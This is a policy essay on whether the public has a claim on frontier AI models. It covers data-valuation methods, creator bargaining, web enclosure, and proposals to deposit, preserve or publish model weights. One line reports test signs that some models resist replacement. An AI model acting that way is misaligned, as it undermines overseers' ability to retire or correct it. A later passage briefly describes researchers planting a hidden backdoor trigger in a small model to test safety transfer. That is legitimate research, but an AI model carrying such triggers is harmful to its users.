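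Google also copied much of the web to build its search index, but few people argued that the public owned part of it. Most publishers accepted the copying because the search engine sent them readers. Brookings (2026) reports that publishers now face falling traffic even though language models use their content to answer questions. If the index was acceptable because it sent traffic back, AI companies owe something that search engines did not.

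A harder objection is that every business uses inherited knowledge. Engineers use calculus without paying for it, and no company invented the language its staff speak. If inheritance gives the public a claim on Claude, it seems to give the public a claim on every bridge and bakery too. Defenders can accept this and answer that the public already collects its share through ordinary taxes, but they then need a reason to treat AI companies differently from other taxpayers. The best available reason is that developers copied almost the entire record and sell a product that competes with the people who keep adding to it. That supports a special charge on AI more clearly than it supports public ownership.

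### Whether the contributors are too many to trace

The third premise has a counterpart in the law of unclaimed property. When an American bank loses touch with the owner of an account, it must eventually hand the money to the state, which keeps it for the owner, who can still claim it. By analogy, the public would hold the claims of contributors whom nobody can identify, and identifiable contributors would keep their own.

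Many contributors are identifiable. Anthropic trained Claude on billions of copyrighted items besides the lyrics in dispute, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), yet the parties to the *Bartz* settlement still listed the books it covered. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Resets Balance of Power for Content Creators* notes that a class action lets creators combine their claims and share legal costs. For new work, Veseling (2026) describes RSL, a standard that lets publishers attach machine-readable terms and prices to their web pages.

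Researchers are also getting better at tracing the influence of training data. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models* (2026) presents RISE, a method that estimates which training examples affected a model's behaviour. RISE ran on a model with 32 billion weights, where two rival methods ran out of memory. Frontier models are probably much larger, and outsiders can't use such a method without the training data, but tracing is now possible in principle.

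A large remainder will stay untraceable, including anonymous forum posts, works by people who died long ago and the everyday usage that shaped the language. The public is the natural heir to that part, but the public's share under the third premise shrinks whenever tracing improves or an author comes forward to claim a share.

### Dividing the value

Economists have a standard way to divide the value of joint work, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time, and credit each with the value that its arrival adds. The Shapley value is the average of those credits over every possible order of arrival:

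share of *i* = average over all orders of [value of the group once *i* has joined − value of the group just before]

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou adapted the method to training data partly because they wondered whether companies should pay people a data dividend.

Suppose that Juniper, the hypothetical frontier model, earns 100. One lab provides computers and staff, and the public record, counted as a single contributor, supplies the data. If neither is useful alone, whichever comes second adds the whole 100. Each comes second in half of the possible orders, so each gets 50.

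Now suppose the lab could earn 60 without the public data, perhaps by buying private data. If the lab arrives first, it adds 60 and the public data adds 40. If the public data arrives first, it adds nothing and the lab adds 100. The lab's average contribution is (60 + 100) ÷ 2 = 80, and the data's is (40 + 0) ÷ 2 = 20.

Finally, suppose there are two interchangeable labs and no substitute for the data. The three contributors can arrive in six orders. The data adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first. It adds 100 in each of the other four, because at least one lab is already there. Its share is therefore 400 ÷ 6, or about 67, and each lab gets about 17. The table also includes two cases in which the data is replaceable instead.

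| Invented case | Labs' total share | Data's total share |
|---|---|---|
| One lab and one body of data, each useless alone | 50 | 50 |
| One lab that could earn 60 without the data | 80 | 20 |
| Two interchangeable labs, one body of data | 33 | 67 |
| One lab, two interchangeable bodies of data | 67 | 33 |
| One lab, 99 interchangeable bodies of data | 99 | 1 |

In the last case the lab needs data as much as in the first, but any one of 99 suppliers can provide it. The data's share falls from 50 to 1, although the model is the same. So Anthropic can say, without contradicting itself, that it needed nearly all public text and that any one part, such as song lyrics, hardly mattered.

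The result therefore depends on who counts as a contributor. The record's share is large if the whole record counts as one contributor, and larger still when several labs compete, but the shares nearly vanish if every author counts separately. Shapley's method doesn't determine which way of counting is right, and counting the record as one contributor assumes that it has a single collective owner, which the inheritance argument is supposed to show.

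An exact calculation is also impractical because it needs the value of every possible combination of contributors. Thirty contributors form more than a billion combinations, and each would need its own training run. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) sets aside methods based on retraining for this reason and uses a score that needs less computation.

### The method of Weyl and Castro Fernandez

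In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, the economist Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez argue that developers already have the information needed to pay for data. Pricing every text exactly is impractical, they say, but two by-products of training make workable estimates possible. Developers can use scaling laws to estimate how much of a model's value comes from data in total, and the data mixture to divide that amount among sources.

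A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data. In a common form,

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens and *E* is the error that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate. In a well-known 2022 estimate from DeepMind, β was 0.28, which means that doubling the data shrinks the last term by about 18%. To get from error to money, an economist also has to know how much customers will pay for a better model. Under textbook assumptions about competition, if 1% more data raises a model's value by 0.3%, then data earns 30% of that value.

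Developers carefully choose the data mixture, which is the proportion of each kind of text used in training. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) presents formulas that take the mixture as an input along with *N* and *D*. In one test, the researchers fitted the formulas to 25 mixtures and then predicted the results of 59 others. A developer that gives a source more weight than its share of the available text must expect that source to be especially useful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that data's share of Juniper's value is 30 out of 100, and that books make up 2% of the available text but 10% of the mixture. Books would then account for 3 of those 30, and each word in a book would count five times as much as the average available word.

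This takes much less computation than Shapley values and is a reasonable way to divide money between, say, journalism and computer code. But a mixture reflects legal risk and supply as well as usefulness. Different kinds of data also help each other (code can improve mathematical reasoning), so a source's proportion is only a rough guide to what it adds. The value of data grows more slowly as a developer adds more, as *Selling Data as a Digital Good with Scaling Valuations* notes, so a price based on the last token may undervalue all the earlier ones. If payments depended on the mixture, a developer would also have a reason to change or misreport it.

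Outsiders would also need to see the breakdown of a model's training text. In *Bartz*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Anthropic keep most of that breakdown for Claude sealed as commercially sensitive, along with figures in an internal document called "Financial Model for Valuing Tokens from Different Sources". At least one lab has therefore already estimated what different kinds of text are worth to it.

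### Anthropic's 2021 memo and data equity

In the summer of 2021, a few months after Anthropic was founded, its leaders circulated a memo called "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers", which became public as an exhibit in *Bartz*. RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026) initially attributed the memo to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. RadicalxChange writes in a later essay that the author is unknown and that Amodei, his co-founder Chris Olah and the researcher Andy Jones commented in the margins.

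According to RadicalxChange, the memo begins by observing that large companies use many people's labour to train AI, keep the profits and may eventually make that labour obsolete. Its author expected AI companies to become more unpopular as they kept taking data, creators to wall off their work and governments to crack down on AI in general. The memo's alternative was to treat each trained model as something like a company, in which data producers would hold equity in proportion to their contributions. The memo calls this "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age". Companies would grant the equity voluntarily at first, and it would later become a norm and then a legal right.

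Amodei wrote in the margin that things might eventually reach this point without a plan, "but not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony". He also saw a collective action problem, since a company that gives away part of its profits is at a disadvantage if its competitors train on the same material for free.

No AI company has adopted the plan, according to RadicalxChange. Anthropic now holds that training is fair use, as the law blog ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld reported in *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (2026). In October 2026 the company pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026). But this is a general fund, not equity for the people whose work trained Claude. The memo shows that insiders took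 the second premise seriously before they faced lawsuits about it, but not that the premise is true. RadicalxChange had campaigned for payments to data producers for years, so it has an interest in presenting the memo as a vindication.

Unlike a one-off licence fee, data equity would let contributors gain if the model succeeded, but they would also share the risk. A single model loses its value quickly, so they would need a stake in the company or in each new model.

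### Collective bargaining by creators

The last row of the Shapley table describes the position of most creators. Each is replaceable, so none can ask for much. If all 99 suppliers negotiated as a single party, the first row would apply and their total would rise from 1 to 50.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that trusted organisations negotiate pay, limits on use and reporting requirements for large groups of writers, researchers and other producers of information. They argue that competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of one more unit, and another copy of a text costs almost nothing. Most of the gain therefore goes to whoever has the money and computers to combine information on a large scale, and people have less reason to produce more of it. Developers could benefit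 from collective bargaining too. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* models the market for human annotators and finds that exploitative pay drives out the best ones, which makes later models worse.

American antitrust law is an obstacle to joint negotiation by rights holders, because competitors who agree on a price may be fixing it illegally. RadicalxChange wants a safe harbour for groups of rights holders, with binding arbitration if talks fail. Its precedent is the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which lets farmers market their crops together. In its legislative framework for AI, the Trump administration also urges Congress to let rights holders negotiate jointly.

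A union has power because its members can stop working. Creators can withhold future work, but developers already have their existing work, and if courts decide that training on public text is fair use, developers won't need permission for most new text either. Any money developers paid also might not reach the people who did the work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, found that only 7 of 24 major data deals paid the original creators.

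Bargaining also competes with the inheritance claim, because money paid to a writers' guild is not available for a public fund. A society that cares mainly about poverty might prefer the fund, since published authors are not its poorest members. Creators have the better claim to payment for particular works that they made and could have sold, while the public's claim covers material that no guild could represent.

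### Which public

Sanders appeals to the labour of mankind, but his bill would pay only Americans. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Dividing that dividend, $350 billion, among the world's 8.3 billion people would give each about $42. If people are owed the payment because humanity wrote the training data, it is hard to see why a retired teacher in Ohio should get $1,000 and a Wikipedia editor in Nairobi nothing.

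Norway's oil doesn't have this problem because it lies in Norwegian waters. Human knowledge has no such location, and language is a poor substitute for one, since people write English in India and Nigeria as well as in the United States.

Supporters of a national fund reply that Congress can tax companies in the United States but cannot run a world treasury, and that a partial remedy may be better than none. That is a reason for Congress to collect the money, but not to keep all of it. Part of the fund could go abroad, as the common heritage principle would require. Supporters also reply that other countries can tax the profits that AI companies earn from their citizens. This works badly for poor countries, which may have contributed a good deal of text but buy little AI.

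A better defence of national ownership relies on what a particular country has done. RadicalxChange distinguishes the claim of people whose work trained the models from the claim of a society that bears AI's risks without sharing the gains. American taxpayers also paid for much of the research behind AI, and the companies depend on American courts and infrastructure. These reasons could justify a national share, but not on grounds of inheritance. Where a government builds a model with public money, its taxpayers likewise have a claim as investors, which would be just as strong if the model had learned nothing from human work.

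### A share of the income or title to the weights

Even if the public has a claim, it may be a claim to money only. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine argued that the earth was originally the common property of the human race but that farmers owned the improvements they made. He concluded that landowners owed the community a ground rent, which would fund a payment of £15 to everyone at 21 and a pension from 50. He did not propose to take the land. Developers could similarly argue that they improved a common resource at great expense, so they may owe rent on the resource but can keep what they made from it.

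Amodei's more recent proposals would also share income but not ownership of the weights. According to Fortune (2026), he suggested in June that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could finance a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. This proposal is based on job losses rather than the use of training data, so it would apply even to a company that had paid for all its training data.

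RadicalxChange objects that tax-funded payments last only as long as they are politically convenient, whereas part-owners are harder to dispossess. This is partly right, but a legislature that can repeal a tax can usually also sell a public shareholding or spend its income on something else. The objection is also an argument for shares in a company, which would still hold title to the weights.

The inheritance argument may support some limits on the developer's other rights. As with the château, a duty to later generations could restrict the right to destroy. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and a law could turn such promises into obligations. Reciprocity could support access for the libraries and universities that maintain the record. Sanders goes further and wants voting shares that would let the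 government block harmful decisions. His reason, that a handful of billionaires should not decide the future of AI, does not depend on who wrote the training data.

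## What enclosure means, and limits short of public ownership

Critics of AI companies often describe the training of closed models as an enclosure of the commons. Enclosure means letting an owner exclude people from a resource that many could use before. Unlike the inheritance argument, this accusation implies that people have lost something they used to have. If they have, some remedies might restore it, or at least limit the loss, while the company keeps title to the weights.

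### From common land to common knowledge

In much of England before the eighteenth century, villagers farmed strips in large open fields and had rights to graze a cow or gather firewood on land they did not own. Landowners could end these rights by agreement or through an act of Parliament. Between 1604 and 1914 Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts, which covered about a fifth of England. Commissioners divided the land into private plots for those who could prove a legal right, and many cottagers who had used the common only by custom got nothing. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2022) found that enclosed parishes had higher crop yields but also more unequal landholding. Enclosure can therefore raise output while wronging the people who lose access to the land.

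In 2003 the law professor James Boyle described a "second enclosure movement", in which legislatures and courts extended intellectual property to things that few people had thought anyone could own, such as human genes, business methods and collections of facts. Boyle also explained how this differs from enclosing land. A field can feed only so many cows, so defenders of the first enclosures could argue that a single owner would prevent overgrazing. Reading a poem doesn't use it up, so defenders of intellectual property usually argue instead that people would write fewer poems without it.

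In a 2003 article on shared knowledge, Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom distinguished ideas from the artifacts that record them, such as books and web pages, and from the facilities that store those artifacts, such as libraries and servers. Reading Wikipedia's explanation of photosynthesis doesn't use it up, but crawlers can overload the site's servers, and its articles go out of date unless volunteers update them. A knowledge commons can therefore fail because its contributors leave, as well as because someone restricts access to it.

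### What training leaves in place

People can still read the texts a model learns from, so training does not enclose them. The weights did not exist before training, so nobody had a customary right to use them either. Timcke writes in *The Enclosure of the Mind* that "the inputs are collective; the infrastructure is private". That is true, as it is of a private university, but it describes an imbalance rather than a loss.

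An essay in the magazine Bot Populi connects enclosure with secrecy. Patents and copyrights were meant to balance private incentives against a growing public domain, while AI companies treat their datasets, architectures and training techniques as trade secrets, which may never become public. This is a better argument, but it still concerns knowledge the public never had. "Enclosure" fits only if people have lost access to something. The most likely losses are on the open web, in the communities that maintain shared resources, and in access to the models' new abilities.

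### Websites that shut out crawlers

Website owners can use a small file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) collected these files from the million most visited websites and found that 10.6% barred GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, while 4.0% barred Google's search crawler. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% barred GPTBot, as did 34.2% of news outlets. According to *terms.txt* (2026), restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in the training collections it discusses as of April 2023. A year later, they covered more than 5% of the text, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

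Site owners get little in return for letting AI crawlers in. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites figures from Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic and began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.

This is enclosure in the ordinary sense, but publishers are imposing it, in response to the AI companies. IT for Change's brief *Governing AI for the Cultural Commons* (2026) likewise warns that restrictions meant to stop scraping are creating new enclosures. Human readers can still visit most of these sites, but people who need to copy pages in bulk, such as researchers, archivists and new developers, lose access.

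Established AI companies lose the least when websites block crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 for one educational dataset came from sites that now block the crawler used to collect it. A company that kept its copy has text that a newcomer can no longer collect. Several newspapers, including The Washington Post and Le Monde, allow OpenAI's crawlers and block the others.

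The effect on the quality of open data is mixed. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of a widely used open dataset that came from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. But the share of text that a classifier rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

The clearest loss to ordinary readers is in web archives. The Wayback Machine, run by the non-profit Internet Archive, has saved copies of web pages since 1996. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* (Lozo, 2026) reports that major news outlets now block it to keep their articles out of AI training. More than 340 local outlets limit its access, according to a Nieman Lab article listed by the Internet Archive. The Internet Archive also quotes one of the article's reporters, who said that no publisher they interviewed could name an AI company that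 had scraped its articles through the archive.

The Internet Archive has an interest in the dispute, but the risk to the historical record is real. A 2024 Pew study found that 38% of web pages from 2013 had disappeared within ten years. The archive's own analysis suggests it saved roughly 15% of the vanished pages. According to the Wayback Machine's director, a senior researcher at The New York Times said the Internet Archive holds material the newspaper cannot find in its own archives.

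### Falling visits and contributions

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, according to the Pew Research Center. The foundation blames generative AI and AI search summaries.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates the effect of Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. It compares about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, because Google made overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France during the study period, which ended in December 2024. Average monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7% for the English versions and 10.8% for the German ones. English traffic was therefore 5.45% lower than if it had followed the German trend (0.843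 ÷ 0.892 = 0.945). A comparison with the French versions gave 4.82%. The effect where an overview appeared was probably larger, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States and Google showed overviews for only some searches.

Visits to Wikipedia can fall without edits falling too. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) studied English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025 and found little evidence that generative AI had changed its long-run trends. A shrinking core of editors was already doing a growing share of the work to discuss and govern the site.

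Language models can also add to a commons. The WikiVault project used one to expand articles on Korean Wikipedia. According to *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), in the week of the edit the length of existing articles rose about ninefold relative to similar articles, and four weeks later it was still 2.6 times as great. Page views roughly doubled, though that estimate is imprecise. Longer articles are not always better, and English Wikipedia's editors decided in March 2026 to block text written by language models.

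Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, has fared much worse. Its users posted 207,204 questions in March 2014 and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). The timing suggests AI is the main cause. The yearly number of questions fell by 39% in the six years from 2016 to 2022, and then by 92% in the three years after ChatGPT appeared. AI is not the only cause, since new users had complained about hostile moderators for years.

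Chatbots may be taking the routine questions and leaving the interesting ones, which would be some consolation. A study by Sharma and Li, described by Knowledge at Wharton, examined 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. Questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, around ChatGPT's debut. Fewer questions than that were posted in total in July 2026, so the gain has not lasted, at least in absolute numbers.

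A knowledge commons can fail through enclosure or by losing its contributors. Stack Overflow is losing contributors, although its old answers are still online. Something closer to enclosure happens when a programmer who used to solve problems in public solves them in private conversations with a chatbot. Each solution helps one person, and the only other record of it may be in the provider's logs. Changing who owns the weights would not make those solutions public. Paying for the upkeep of shared resources, or giving people an easy way to publish what they learned from a chatbot, would do more.

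### Exclusion from the new models

People can also lack access to the models' capabilities. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public but offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two share the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Governments also limit access. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported.

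In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue that everyone should have a right to what AI systems produce. They point out that patents and copyrights expire, and that public libraries lend books to people who cannot buy them. They believe models trained on public knowledge should not serve only those who can pay.

People without access to Mythos are often worse off than before it existed, because they compete with people who have it. A small law firm loses clients if its larger rivals have an assistant that it cannot get, even though nobody has taken anything from it. Crowcroft and colleagues make a similar point about people whose years of training lose their value when others can rent the same skill.

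This is a harm, but calling it enclosure uses the word too loosely. Most people can use some frontier model at a modest price, but customers of a closed model cannot inspect it, modify it or keep it after the company withdraws it.

### The case against total enclosure

The evidence so far does not show that the public should own the weights. It fits better with the weaker thesis that a company may be justified in keeping exclusive control of a model, but not if there is no time limit, outside inspection, preservation or access.

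The argument for this thesis starts from two reasons for exclusive control. A developer that could not exclude its rivals would struggle to recover the cost of training, and one that published a dangerous model could never recall it. But the first reason lasts only until the developer has recovered its costs and earned a fair return. The second justifies guarding the weights, but not turning away a trustworthy inspector or deleting the last copy. Control beyond what these reasons require needs some other defence.

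Someone who thinks that people own what they make, whatever the consequences, will reject this starting point. Most of the law on exclusive rights in information conflicts with that view, since patents and copyrights expire and patents require publication. Trade secrets are the awkward exception. Coca-Cola has kept its recipe secret for more than a century, and few people think it has a duty to disclose it.

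The usual justification for letting trade secrets last is that anyone may discover them independently. That freedom is real for a soft drink recipe, but for a frontier model it is useful only to the few companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. The public also has a greater interest in models that hospitals and governments rely on than in a soft drink.

The thesis does not depend on the inheritance argument, so it would apply equally to a model trained entirely on licensed text. AI companies already accept several of these limits voluntarily, and much of the practical dispute is about whether they should be free to drop them.

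### A fixed term

A fixed term would start when a company first sold access to a model. When the term ended, the company would have to publish the weights and the code needed to run them. Elon Musk's company xAI has already done something similar voluntarily, publishing the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, about a year after launching it.

With a patent, the inventor publishes the invention near the start of the term and others wait to use it, whereas weights would stay secret until the end. A company could lose or delete them before then, so a fixed term would require depositing a copy at the start. Lawmakers would also have to define whether a small update counts as a new model, since each new version might otherwise restart the term.

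The main objection is that publication is irreversible, and a model may still be dangerous when its term expires. Supporters can reply that a regulator should test each model before publication and extend the term if the model is still too dangerous. The company should not make that decision, because it would gain commercially from exaggerating the danger. A term that starts at the first sale would also not cover models that a company keeps for internal use.

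### Deposit and preservation

Patent law had a similar problem with microorganisms. A written description often isn't enough for another scientist to reproduce a strain, so inventors may have to deposit a sample. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, recognised institutions keep these samples for at least 30 years. An archive for model weights could hold an encrypted copy of each model with its code and documentation. Several other institutions would each hold part of the key, and the law would specify when they could combine the parts, for example at the end of a fixed term, after a bankruptcy or on a court's order.

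An archive of all frontier models would increase the risk of theft, because every extra copy is another target and the collection would be very valuable to a hostile intelligence agency. But an archive does not have to run the models, so it can keep the files offline in separate places, where they are much harder to steal than copies on servers that answer customers all day. Some risk would remain, so the most dangerous models might stay with the developer, under inspection, until the developer retires them.

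Preservation requires less of a developer than deposit, because the developer can keep the only copy. In its 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models and of models with significant internal use. Its reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to particular models, signs in tests that some models resist replacement, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also interviews each model before retirement and keeps the record. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

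Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights does not include public access. The company is exploring ways to keep some retired models available, but says that the cost of serving models rises roughly in line with their number. Even if nobody outside the company may run the weights, preserving them keeps later access possible, and storing a two-terabyte file costs only about $50 a month at ordinary cloud prices. The bigger weakness is that the promise ends with the company. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors would decide what happened to the weights, unless an archive already had a copy.

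### Access for researchers

Researchers who use a closed model through its public service see only its answers. To find out why it gave them, they may need to read the model's internal values as it runs, or fine-tune it and compare the results. A company can allow this without handing over the weights. The researcher sends a program to the company's servers, where it runs with access to the weights, and only the results come back. Statistical agencies use similar arrangements for confidential census and tax records.

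Companies object that such access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal the weights. Checking results before release and limiting how much data can leave the server would reduce that risk. But a company that also chooses the researchers can exclude its critics. The EU's Digital Services Act has a better procedure for large online platforms, in which national regulators vet researchers who ask for internal data. A similar rule for AI could cover retired models too. Scientists who published results on Claude Opus 4 can no longer rerun their experiments through Anthropic's own service, which stopped serving the model in June 2026.

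### Small analog models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, propose a way to open up research without publishing the frontier model. Any company that released a frontier model would also have to publish a small relative of it, with these features:

- It would have 0.5–5% as many weights as the frontier model.
- The company would train it on the same data, with a similar architecture, and then distil it from the frontier model.
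- The company would publish its weights under a permissive licence one to three months after deploying the frontier model, along with a general description of the data and the scripts or equivalent documentation.
- Before publication, the company would check that the small model did not help people misuse or extract the large one.

The scheme would be voluntary for a year and compulsory after that. Fines or a temporary ban on new releases would enforce it.

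The proposal assumes that safety methods developed on a small model will work on a large one. Researchers planted a hidden trigger that made a model with 0.5 billion weights misbehave. They found a steering vector, a set of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal calculations. After they translated the vector for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, the trigger worked less than 5% of the time, down from about 100%. Another group moved steering vectors from models with 1 billion or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion.

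The largest increase in model size in these steering experiments was eightfold, but an analog model would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its frontier model. Some dangerous abilities might also appear only in the larger model. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and recommend continued testing. They all work at the AI company Martian, and one of them led the first experiment, so independent tests at larger scales would be valuable. Even if safety methods did not transfer, outsiders could still learn something about the training data from the small model.

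They estimate that a model with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of a frontier model. That is probably too low if the company uses the same data. A training run takes roughly 6 calculations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb. For 8 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, that is about 480 sextillion calculations (480 followed by 21 zeros), or roughly half a million chip-hours, which would cost about $1 million at $2 an hour. This is still less than 1% of a training run that costs several hundred million dollars, so cost is not a good reason to reject the proposal.

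The safeguards are less convincing. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that regulators issue guidelines on filtering outputs, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without a filter. The real protection is the analog models' small size, and that protection may weaken as small models improve. Regulators would need to judge each analog model by what it can do as well as by its size.

### One model under three terms

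Suppose a company releases Juniper, the hypothetical frontier model, in December 2026, and the law requires it to publish the weights after two, five or twenty years. How much revenue would the company lose?

If revenue from Juniper falls steadily by a factor of *d* each year, the share of its lifetime revenue earned after *t* years is 1/*d*^*t*. One possible value for *d* is 13, which matches the yearly fall in the cost of AI performance. Customers may stay with a familiar model for longer than that suggests, so the table also shows *d* = 3.

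| Term | Publication | Revenue still to come (13-fold decline) | Revenue still to come (threefold decline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | December 2028 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 5 years | December 2031 | 0.0003% | 0.4% |
| 20 years | December 2046 | practically none | practically none |

Retirement dates also suggest that a two-year term would cost little in sales. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates 12 to 15 months after the date in the model's name for most Claude models from 2025. Anthropic retires models to free up computers for newer ones, so these dates show how long models stay in service, not how long they remain commercially valuable. The company might lose more from rivals studying the published weights to learn about newer models built with the same methods.

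Juniper might still be dangerous after its price falls, because its abilities would not fade. By 2028, software companies may have fixed many of the flaws that it could find in 2026. The human body cannot be fixed in the same way, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 might still do so in 2031. Computers will also be cheaper by then, so more people could run it. Publishing Juniper's weights would matter less if equally capable open models already existed. If Juniper were like Claude Fable 5.2, publishing the weights that ordinary customers use would also publish the model meant only for vetted organisations, because safeguards outside the weights would not come with them.

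A twenty-year term, like that of a patent, would therefore be safest for the company and nearly useless to everyone except historians. A five-year term would suit researchers who compare generations of models. Only the two-year term would release models the public might still want to use, but it would also be the most likely to release a dangerous one.

The best compromise is probably to deposit Juniper's weights and open them to inspection from the first day, then review them after two years. If open models already matched Juniper on tests of dangerous abilities, the company would publish the weights. If not, it would license Juniper to vetted users until a later review. A hospital that had spent a year checking Juniper's answers against its patient records could then keep using it on its own computers instead of starting again with a replacement.

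## Whether exclusive control speeds or slows innovation

Making companies publish their weights after two years would be a mistake if it stopped them from training better models, but it might be worth some lost investment if it let many more people build on existing models. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly with patents, and some of their best evidence comes from studies of human genes and telephone equipment.

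### The incentive argument

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, while copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Suppose the developer of Juniper, the hypothetical frontier model, spent $1 billion to produce it. Running it costs anyone $2 per million tokens, and the developer charges $5. At a margin of $3 per million tokens, the developer recovers the $1 billion after selling about 333 trillion tokens.

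Now suppose rivals can get the weights for free. They also pay $2 to run the model, but they don't have a billion dollars to recover, so one of them charges $4. The developer has to match that price, another rival offers $3, and competition pushes the price down towards $2. Juniper's customers benefit, but investors who expect this won't fund a successor.

The argument requires only enough profit to cover the cost of the model, failed attempts and the capital the developer raised, not permanent control. Public money can also pay for things that are easy to copy, so exclusion isn't the only way to fund them.

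The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) applies the argument to AI in its brief *A Framework for Understanding and Evaluating AI Commercialization Strategies*. It holds that closed development gives companies an advantage over competitors and so a reason to invest in research, while companies that release their technology may struggle to earn money from it. But ICLE expects the best approach to vary with the technology and the market, and opposes rules that favour either open or closed development.

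### Creative destruction

So far the argument has treated rivals as copiers, but a developer can also lose its profits to someone with a better model. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a theory of growth around this possibility, for which they shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. In the economy that Aghion and Howitt (1992), in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction*, describe, each innovation makes the previous one obsolete. Firms pay researchers, who find improvements at unpredictable times. Whoever finds one has a monopoly on the best product until somebody else finds a better one. In a simple version of the model,

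value of an innovation = yearly profit ÷ (interest rate + expected number of successors per year)

Suppose Juniper earns $1 billion a year and the interest rate is 10%. If a better model arrives once every ten years on average, Juniper is worth 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1), or $5 billion. If one arrives every year, Juniper is worth about $0.9 billion, and if two arrive every year, about $0.5 billion. The prospect of more future research therefore discourages research now. More market power encourages research, because it raises the yearly profit.

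More market power is not necessarily good for society. A lab that displaces Juniper gains all of Juniper's customers, but much of its profit has only moved from one company to the other. Aghion and Howitt call this business stealing, and it can lead firms to do too much research. But every innovation also helps later innovators, who pay nothing for it, so firms may do too little. Growth can therefore be faster or slower than would be best. In a 1990 draft of the paper, Aghion and Howitt concluded that an unregulated economy tends to produce too many innovations, each of them too small. This may be plausible for AI, where companies release minor updates every few weeks.

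### The defence of some market power in AI

Goldstein and Salib (2026) use this theory in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* to defend some market power in AI. They argue that innovation is greatest at a "sweet spot" where companies face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit when they succeed. They think the AI industry may be near it. About four companies compete at the frontier, and the leader can charge extra for whatever only its model can do. Within about six months, other companies offer something nearly as good for little or nothing, so the leader has to improve again.

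Goldstein and Salib's evidence includes falling prices. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. They date o3 to January of that year, but OpenAI released it in April, so the price fell even faster than they suggest.

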